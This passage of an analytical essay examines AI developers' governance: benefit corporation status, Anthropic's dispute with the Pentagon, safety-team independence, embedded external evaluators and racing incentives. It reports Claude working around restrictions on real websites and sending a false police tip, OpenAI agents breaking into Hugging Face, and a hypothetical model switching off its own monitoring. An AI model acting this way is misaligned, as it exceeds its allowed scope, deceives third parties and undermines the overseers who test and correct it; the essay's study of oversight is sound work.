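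xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in May 2024, but the change became public only later. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company continued to describe itself as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in an all-share deal that valued it at about $250 billion, and the business is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the use of the PBC form by AI companies "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". xAI is probably the best example for that argument, because it claimed the status after giving it up. But xAI is weak evidence of how benefit corporations behave, because it held the status for 13 months, while it was still a new company, and never had a guardian who could have objected to the change. The Index's reviewers now find no evidence of a meaningful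 safety team at xAI, and they criticise its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised images of real people, including children.

#### Two newer companies

Two former OpenAI leaders closely involved in the 2023 crisis later founded their own companies. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, saying its first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then. A company without customers has one less source of pressure to release models early, but it depends entirely on investors' patience. Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 as a PBC, without an outside guardian like Anthropic's trust.

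The Index grades neither company. Safe Superintelligence's plan in particular leaves outsiders with no releases to judge, so its promise to put safety first has so far been almost impossible to check.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The February 2026 dispute is better evidence than the grades, because it forced Anthropic to choose between a stated principle and an important customer. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Anthropic had been working with the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) But Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

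Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove both limits by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise the department would stop using Claude and penalise the company further under national security powers, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei refused the evening before the deadline.

Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop dealing with it. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power and also sell to the military. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban. It said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and promised to sue.

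The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter's wording covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

Anthropic therefore took a very large risk in February, even though the immediate damage was smaller than Hegseth had threatened. But the principle it defended was fairly narrow. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Iran that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know whether the military had used Claude, but that such use would not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. The Index's reviewers praised Anthropic's two limits but criticised its "questionable military engagements".

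#### Did conviction matter more than form?

Goldblatt, whose abstract LexBlog carries, thinks "leadership conviction, not corporate form" explains why Anthropic resisted and OpenAI did not.

The opposing view is that leaders can act on their convictions only if somebody protects them from the people who will lose money. If two chief executives are equally determined to refuse a customer, but one answers to investors who can replace him within a week, only the other may get to refuse. An observer who compared the one who refused with a third chief executive who never wanted to refuse would conclude that only conviction mattered.

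Anthropic's structure gave Amodei some protection. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that PBC status makes it harder for shareholders to sue a board that puts safety ahead of profit. He also said that Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion, held no voting shares. In February 2026 preferred shareholders filled only one board seat, while Amodei and his sister held two. Investors would have found it very difficult to remove him.

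But much of this protection had little to do with the mission. The trust did not yet have its board majority. An ordinary corporation can also sell non-voting shares to its backers, and the business judgment rule would protect its directors too. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who hold most of the votes at their companies, are at least as secure as Amodei. Musk's company has used that security quite differently and, according to the Index, is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". Israel himself described the PBC form as "a flexibility, not a mandate".

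The structure was also poorly suited to this dispute. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI companies have designed their governance to resist shareholders, whereas the pressure on Anthropic came from a customer that could also use the powers of the state. A trust can stop investors from punishing a chief executive who refuses such a customer, but the customer can still punish the company.

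Goldblatt is most persuasive about OpenAI. Its nonprofit had plenty of formal power, but there is no sign that it used any of it in the dispute. A guardian cannot be relied on to supply a conviction that the company's leaders lack. Goldblatt is less persuasive when he dismisses corporate form altogether, because Anthropic had both a determined leader and a structure that protected him.

To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case of a leader with Amodei's views at a company whose investors could easily dismiss him. It would favour Goldblatt's explanation if he refused the Pentagon and kept his job, and the opposing view if the board replaced him and accepted the contract. DeepMind is perhaps the nearest case, since its leaders wanted independence but had to stay under Google's control. Some of its employees have objected to Google's military contracts, but Hassabis has not publicly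 challenged Google over them, so we do not know what Google would do if he did.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, but its systems were still not reliable. In October 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

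In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These incidents were much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but, as in that case, a model that was supposed to be under test affected people outside the company, and the developer was slow to find out. Anthropic's trust could hardly have prevented this directly. It elects directors, who oversee managers, who oversee the engineers who decide whether a test can reach the internet. The test would probably be over before a question about its internet connection reached the trustees.

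Anthropic's reported incidents do not show that it is more careless than developers that have reported nothing, because the number a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches its records and how much it chooses to publish. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, finds half and discloses all of those, while another has 200, finds a tenth and discloses half of those. The first would report 50 incidents and the second 10, even though the second had twice as many. Until every developer has to search and report in the same way, we cannot use incident counts to judge which structure works best.

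### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

Among the five American companies in the Index, the two with guardians ranked first and second. There are ten possible pairs, so a random ranking would produce this result one time in ten, which makes it suggestive but weak evidence. Including the Chinese and French companies would lower the chance to one in 36, but they differ from the American ones in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

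For example, all four publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least some of their models, so anyone can run and alter them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a new tracker found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. None of these four companies has a mission guardian either. If their models behave badly, the cause could be the open weights, the lack of a guardian, different regulations or something else.

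The American companies are almost as hard to compare. Anthropic is a young company still run by its founders, while Google DeepMind is part of a huge business that makes most of its money from advertising. They also attract different people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks he joined Anthropic. If researchers who care about safety keep moving to the company with the best reputation for it, that company will do better safety work even if its legal structure has no direct effect. The structure may still contribute indirectly by helping to attract them.

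Following each company over time avoids some of these problems, because size and founders vary less within a company from year to year than between companies. But the Index's grades also changed for companies that kept the same legal form. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI, which had already been an ordinary corporation for two years, fell from D to F, though its failure to answer the survey may explain some of the drop. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary that a single more generous reviewer could have reversed the change. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer. These other changes would hide any effect of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring.

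Comparing more companies would help, but few can afford to train frontier models. Researchers could learn more from records of individual decisions, which would show what managers planned before a guardian intervened and what they did afterwards. OpenAI's two formal delays are the obvious place to start, but the company has not said whether its managers would have waited anyway.

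## What would change inside a company that put safety first?

Engineers and middle managers, rather than directors and trustees, make most of the decisions that determine whether a model is safe. They decide which tests to run, how long to spend on them and whom to tell about the results. OpenAI's staff, for example, made most of the choices that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that put safety first would have to change the conditions its engineers and managers work under, starting with how much computing power they get.

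### Computing power and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it and gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Safety researchers need a lot of computing power because they often have to train or run large models to find out whether a method works.

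Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to getting its 20% share of compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups.

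Altman renewed the promise that summer, this time, according to The Decoder, as a pledge to spend at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources on safety measures. Under the original promise, one team would get a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and under 1% after three. The new promise grows with the company, so it is more generous on paper. But it leaves open which work counts as safety, and teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests might qualify. It is also harder to check than the original, because Leike could tell whether his team had its chips, but hardly anyone could tell whether a whole company was spending a fifth of its computing power on safety.

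OpenAI has closed other safety teams since. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also broken up its Mission Alignment team and reassigned the staff. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, estimated that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the year after the old board was ousted (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

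When a company closes a safety team, the members may do the same research elsewhere in the company, perhaps closer to the products, so safety work doesn't have to shrink. But they no longer have a leader who can notice that the company has broken a promise to them and complain to the board.

Current figures for the share of staff or computing power that goes to safety are scarce, and one of the few public numbers covers only evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI from inside developers. Anthropic's part is about $200 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $45 billion a year it has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Anthropic also spends money on its own safety research, so the full share is higher,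 but outsiders can't tell by how much.

#### What a fixed share would cost

A safety-first company could put a fixed share of its chips under the control of its head of safety, publish the share, and define what counts towards it. Suggestions for how much of its money a developer should spend on safety range from a tenth to nearly a third. The company could also commit in advance to raise the share of chips when its models reached certain abilities, so that its leaders wouldn't have to argue about it while competing with other developers.

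Giving up 20% of its computing power would slow the company down less than it might seem. If its computing power triples every year, 80% of today's total is what it had about two and a half months ago, so it would fall about that far behind, assuming progress depends only on computing power. If computing power only doubles every year, the gap is nearly four months.

At Anthropic's rate of spending, 20% would still cost about $9 billion a year. Investors might accept that from a company far ahead of its rivals, but a company only two months ahead would lose its lead.

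### Who the safety staff answer to

Caputo thinks developers should organise their safety teams like independent agencies, which are government bodies that the president cannot fully control. His main example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. A president who controlled it might boost the economy before every election and cause inflation afterwards. The Fed's governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for good cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns.

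Caputo compared this with OpenAI's arrangements in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group in consultation with the board, and its membership changed every year. The policy did not protect the group's members or the testers from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, yet it got its information from groups whose members he chose. OpenAI adopted a second version of the policy in 2025, but the advisory group is still internal.

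Caputo proposes four changes:

- The board would have to approve appointments to the safety unit.
- Managers could not dismiss its members for unwelcome findings.
- The unit would report directly to the board.
- A separate fund, which did not depend on the company's growth, would pay for its work.

#### One release decision

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. On 10 February its testers find that the model switched off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 trials. They can't tell whether this is a quirk of the test or something the model would do in ordinary use, and they want to investigate.

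| | Ordinary chain of command | Independent safety unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hears first | A head of safety appointed by the chief executive | A head of safety approved by the board |
| Further tests | Wait for chips that product teams are using | Start at once, with the unit's own money |
| What the board receives | Management's summary, recommending release with extra monitoring | The unit's report and the chief executive's reply |
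| Who decides | The chief executive, unless the board overrules him | The chief executive, unless the board overrules him |
| If the testers keep objecting | Managers can reassign or dismiss them | Managers need a good cause that the board accepts |

Caputo doesn't give the safety unit a veto, so the same people have the final say in both cases, and the main difference is what the board knows. In the ordinary chain, the warning can disappear without anyone lying. The head of safety may sincerely think 3 in 200 is a quirk, and the advisory group may agree with her. If doubtful results have to pass through three people, and each person forwards four out of five, the board will hear about only about half of them.

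If the company had an independent unit, the new tests might show by late February that the fault appears only in the testing software, and the company could release the model on time. If the tests showed that the fault also appears in ordinary use, the board could still side with the chief executive, but it would know the risk it was taking.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

Caputo admits that independence would add friction and divert money from useful products. Directors would also face more false alarms. If the testers had 20 doubtful results a year, a part-time board would receive all 20 instead of about ten, and it would need its own technical staff to sort them.

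He also notes that American courts had been turning against independent agencies, partly because such agencies limit the president's power. That objection is weaker inside a company. Voters elect a president to run the government, so there is a democratic case for letting the president control it, but nobody outside a developer elects its chief executive.

The boards are a bigger weakness. Caputo's unit depends on directors who are willing to protect it, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. An independent unit can give such directors better information but can't make them act on it.

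The separate fund would protect salaries better than computing power. An endowment earning 4% would need $2.5 billion to support a unit of 100 people who each cost $1 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's value at its share sale. Paying for $9 billion of computing a year would require an endowment of $225 billion. The unit's staff could therefore have secure jobs and still have to ask management for chips, which is roughly what reportedly happened to Superalignment. A rule reserving part of the company's chips for the unit would be more realistic than an endowment, although the board would have to enforce it.

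Another risk is that the safety unit becomes isolated from the rest of the company. Product engineers may stop mentioning small problems to people who report directly to the board, and testers who work apart from the engineers may not understand how a system works. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs but misjudged them, and people further from the work might have done worse. A company could reduce this risk by seating safety engineers with the product teams while letting the safety unit decide their pay and promotion.

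### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had examined OpenAI's records of the attack. The third, programme manager Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

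Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she'd had access for recruiting work, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

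OpenAI said the three employees it fired had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, and "strongly" agreed with the fired employees' safety recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

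Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Protection from dismissal might not have saved the three, since even the Fed's governors can be removed for good cause, and leaking secrets would qualify. But it would have required OpenAI to give its reasons in writing to someone other than the managers concerned. If the reasons were good, the remaining staff would have learned that they could still talk to METR. Instead, the three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. That fear would hurt OpenAI's safety work even if every dismissal was justified.

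#### Protection for whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts required departing staff to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. The Decoder reports that OpenAI dropped both terms, and Altman said he wanted people to feel comfortable raising concerns.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California's SB 53 has since given some legal protection to staff who assess catastrophic risks, but mainly when they report to officials or to people inside the company with power to act, so it probably wouldn't cover a conversation with METR. A safety-first company would write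 into its contracts a way to report to an independent organisation, and define in advance which secrets staff may share with an approved evaluator. With those terms in place, Korbak and OpenAI might at least have agreed on what the rules were.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Before then, outsiders had mostly just tested the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes assessments that confirm or add to the company's own evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. An evaluator who works inside the company can also look at how it trains and monitors models before release, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

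OpenAI announced its first four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group says it will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
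- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

The assessors can use some internal models, training data and monitoring records, but they don't have the access of an employee, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that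 it expects to deepen the relationships.

The access to Slack matters because the warnings before the July break-in were scattered among several teams. An outsider who could read the teams' messages might have connected the warnings, but one who could speak only to people on an approved list would have had to guess whom to ask.

#### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI will see it first and may ask for redactions of confidential material. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing directly about the kind of model that caused the most trouble in 2026. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions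 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

The most important term may be that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which apparently has no researchers of its own, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. For the first time, the committee's members would have a detailed technical report by people who don't work for OpenAI's managers, though they would still have to decide what to do with it.

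#### How independent are they?

OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, which gives it some say over who assesses it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement could still make models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI.

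Anthropic has gone further on access. In October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). It can require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

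Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Part of its funding came through a programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges adds that about 35 people cannot keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can remove them at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government.

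Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make Anthropic fix the problems it describes. The argument about friendships is weaker, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and most of those people know one another. METR has also published findings that its hosts may not have welcomed. Its work on the Hugging Face attack revealed the scale of what OpenAI's agents had done, and its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation.

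Accenture, Anthropic's other large evaluator, has plenty of staff, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the models.

A safety-first company could meet some of these objections by treating evaluators the way Caputo would treat the safety unit. The board, rather than management, would choose them and sign multi-year contracts that managers couldn't end in response to a critical report. An industry-wide fund could pay them. Anthropic concedes that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet.

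### Paying people to be careful

Staff who own shares have a reason to prefer an early release, so the obvious remedy is to pay them a bonus for safety. Microsoft made a similar change in 2024, tying part of its top executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity.

Safety-linked bonuses are likely to be too small to matter. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of shares and has a $1 million bonus, 20% of which depends on safety. If releasing a model on time would raise the share price by 2%, the executive gains $1 million from the release and risks at most $200,000 of the bonus. To offset that incentive, the company would have to attach safety conditions to the shares. For example, executives might receive their shares only several years after a major release, and lose them if they turned out to have ignored a serious warning.

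Companies can also easily reward the wrong thing. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The next year the rig's owner, Transocean, told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, because its overall rate of incidents was low. It based part of its executives' bonuses on that measure. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to the victims' families.

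An AI developer that paid bonuses for having few incidents could have the same trouble, and its staff would also have a reason not to look for them. It would be better to reward testers for finding faults and managers for fixing them promptly. Even that wouldn't help much with a catastrophe that has never happened, since nobody can measure how well a manager prevented it.

The simplest change would be to pay the people with power over a release entirely in cash. Most developers couldn't afford to pay all their staff this way, but they could afford it for a safety unit of 100 people. The unit's members would give up the chance of getting very rich, so the company would have to find people willing to accept that, who might also be well suited to the job.

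### Yudkowsky's six criteria

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a company could make all these changes and still be unfit to build AGI. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and published in 2022, he sets out what an adequate project would need:

- **Trustworthy command.** People who can be trusted control the project and its technology, in practice as well as in law.
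- **Research closure.** The project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself.
- **Strong security.** Outsiders can't steal or misuse its work.
- **Commitment to the common good.** Its leaders and staff credibly want a good outcome for everyone.
- **Alignment mindset.** Someone who deeply understands how AGI could go wrong has technical control, or so much influence that nobody can overrule them. Everyone else expects the work to be extremely hard and dangerous.
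- **Enough resources.** The project can stay at least a year ahead of less careful ones.

The fifth criterion is the furthest from current practice. By Yudkowsky's standard, the head of safety would decide how to build the model, rather than test it after others had built it. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have come closest, because the company's chief scientist led it himself. Yet he and Leike reportedly could not even get the chips that OpenAI had publicly promised them.

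Caputo wants people with different interests to check one another, whereas Yudkowsky wants to give great authority to someone who really understands the problem. Caputo's separation of powers would help a lot if the main danger is that good engineers work under commercial pressure. But if the main danger is that almost nobody understands how to control AGI, a committee that receives honest reports may still approve a disaster. OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support for both views. The dismissed researchers complained of pressure from managers, but the staff also failed to understand what they were seeing before the break-in.

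Yudkowsky's criteria are hard to use as a checklist. Outsiders can count chips or read a contract, but they can't easily tell whether a leader has the right mindset, and the people most confident of having it may be the most dangerous. Keeping research secret also makes outside scrutiny harder. A company could try to allow scrutiny while keeping its secrets by letting evaluators see everything but publish only their conclusions, which is roughly Anthropic's aim. The last criterion is hard to meet because a project can't easily get a year ahead of its rivals while spending a fifth of its chips on safety and waiting for its board. Trying to do so could also push the rivals to hurry.

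### When safety research speeds up AI

Even if a company spends its whole safety budget, the research can help it build AGI sooner. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two actions was better. They saw it as a way to make AI do what people want when nobody can write down an exact goal. OpenAI later used the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

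That research made models more obedient as well as more useful, and other companies would probably have found something similar, though some would still count it as a failure of safety research. Such work makes it hard for a safety-first company to measure how much it is giving up for safety. If half of a 20% safety reserve goes to research that product teams would have paid for anyway, the company is giving up only 10%. A head of safety could count only the projects that the company would not fund for commercial reasons alone. That would usually include work on detecting sabotage by models, but often exclude work on making them follow instructions.

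Even this test would not work well for Superalignment's central plan, which was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. No customer had asked for such a system, so the test would have counted it as safety work in 2023. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and by 2026 developers were already using AI to build the next models faster. Without a rule about what such a system may work on, the head of safety could end up funding the company's fastest route to AGI.

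## Can one developer hold back alone, or does it take law?

One developer can lower the risk from its own models by waiting, but it can't make its rivals wait. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training on their own in late 2026, but only for weeks. A much longer slowdown would probably need rules that bind every leading developer, and the United States had no such rules in early December 2026.

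The racing objection applies even to a company with perfect governance. Suppose its guardians care only about safety, its staff support them, and it stops work on its next model. Customers who wanted that model buy a rival's instead. Researchers who wanted to build it take jobs at the rival, which spends its extra revenue on chips. A year later, the most powerful models belong to people who worry less about safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes the same point about harmful products. If one company gives up the profit, he argues, another may fill the gap.

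### When waiting alone reduces the risk

Suppose a careful company and a rival are each about to build a much more powerful model. Each can race or wait several months to test its work. Together they will earn $100 billion, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets $80 billion. A company that races has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company that waits has a 2% chance.

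The total risk depends on how a catastrophe could happen. Either company's model might cause one, for example through a cyberattack by escaped agents. Or perhaps only the first AGI matters, because the company that builds it gets so far ahead that later models make little difference. In that case, we assume that a company racing alone builds it first, and that otherwise each company has an even chance.

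| Careful company | Rival | Profits (careful company, rival) | Risk if either model could cause a catastrophe | Risk if only the first AGI matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | Races | $50 billion, $50 billion | 12% | 6% |
| Waits | Races | $20 billion, $80 billion | 8% | 6% |
| Races | Waits | $80 billion, $20 billion | 8% | 6% |
| Waits | Waits | $50 billion, $50 billion | 4% | 2% |

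Each company earns $30 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does. But if both race, they earn the same as if both had waited, and the risk is three times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If either model could cause a catastrophe, waiting alone still cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. For an accident that would do $500 billion of harm, that reduction is worth $20 billion. Waiting would lose the developer's own shareholders $30 billion, so a board that weighed the reduction against that loss would race. If the board cared equally about everyone, it would wait, because the rival's shareholders would gain the same $30 billion.

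If only the first AGI matters, waiting alone leaves the risk at 6% and gives the rival the lead. It could also raise the risk if the rival is less careful. Suppose the careful company has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe when it races, and its rival has an 8% chance. The risk is 6% if both race, but 8% if the careful company waits.

The known incidents of 2026 fit the first kind of danger better. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests in June, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic was doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Any leading developer could cause an accident like that, so each one that takes more care reduces the risk.

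But one company's caution reduces the risk less when there are more companies. With five developers like those in the table, the risk is about 27% if all race, 23% if one waits, and 10% if all wait. The second kind of danger may also become more realistic as AI does more of the work of building AI, because a company that automates its research first could widen its lead over the rest.

The table also treats the rival's choice as fixed. A rival that was hurrying only because the careful company was close behind might slow down if that company did. Another might see a chance to take the lead and hurry more. No one has good evidence on which is more likely.

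### What a careful leader can do for the whole industry

Supporters of careful developers reply that a company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave. Anthropic's chief executive calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A careful company publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and attracts researchers who want to work somewhere responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

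OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, which is good evidence for his view. But a few evaluators in the office are a small burden on a developer and hardly slow it down. Pledges to pause are much harder to keep, and all four leading American developers that had made them have weakened or dropped them. Developers may therefore be more likely to follow a leader's example when the precaution is a small burden.

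Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence when it leads, but it also speeds up its rivals, who have a stronger reason to race if its new model is much better than theirs.

#### Influence on the law

A leading developer can also get lawmakers' attention, and Anthropic has long given this as a reason for staying at the frontier. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) looks at how the company used that influence in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating.

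The draft would have required outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm that allowing the model might cause. It would also have overridden California's AI safety law, SB 53, and similar laws in other states.

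Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. He credits Anthropic with good provisions on security and on AI that does AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks later Amodei proposed much stronger powers for the government. Anthropic had spent the year in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so it understandably feared officials who can block a company's products. The episode is still a problem for the argument that a careful leader will produce better laws, because Anthropic's draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress.

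### When the mission is a reason to race

A mission to build safe AGI can also encourage a company to go faster. In its Charter, OpenAI argues that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a good effect on AGI. A director who believed this could vote against every long delay without considering profit.

Suppose each of the two companies in the table thinks it has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe when it races and its rival has an 8% chance. Each concludes that stepping aside would raise the risk from 6% to 8%, so each races to protect humanity. They can't both be the safer one, and the risk would have been 2% if both had waited. Replacing profit-seeking directors with idealists would not help here, because idealists may be more certain that their own company should win.

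Amodei rejects this reading of Anthropic's strategy. He says the aim is to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not to reach powerful AI before careless developers do. But in the same essay he argues against a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He may well be right, but a company can use that argument to justify moving very fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition. He doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself.

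### Three promises to hold back

#### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter makes the most ambitious promise, which is to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. This could solve the problem in the table even if only the first AGI matters, because a leader with no rival close behind can take its time. If that leader waited, the risk would fall from 6% to 2% without any new law.

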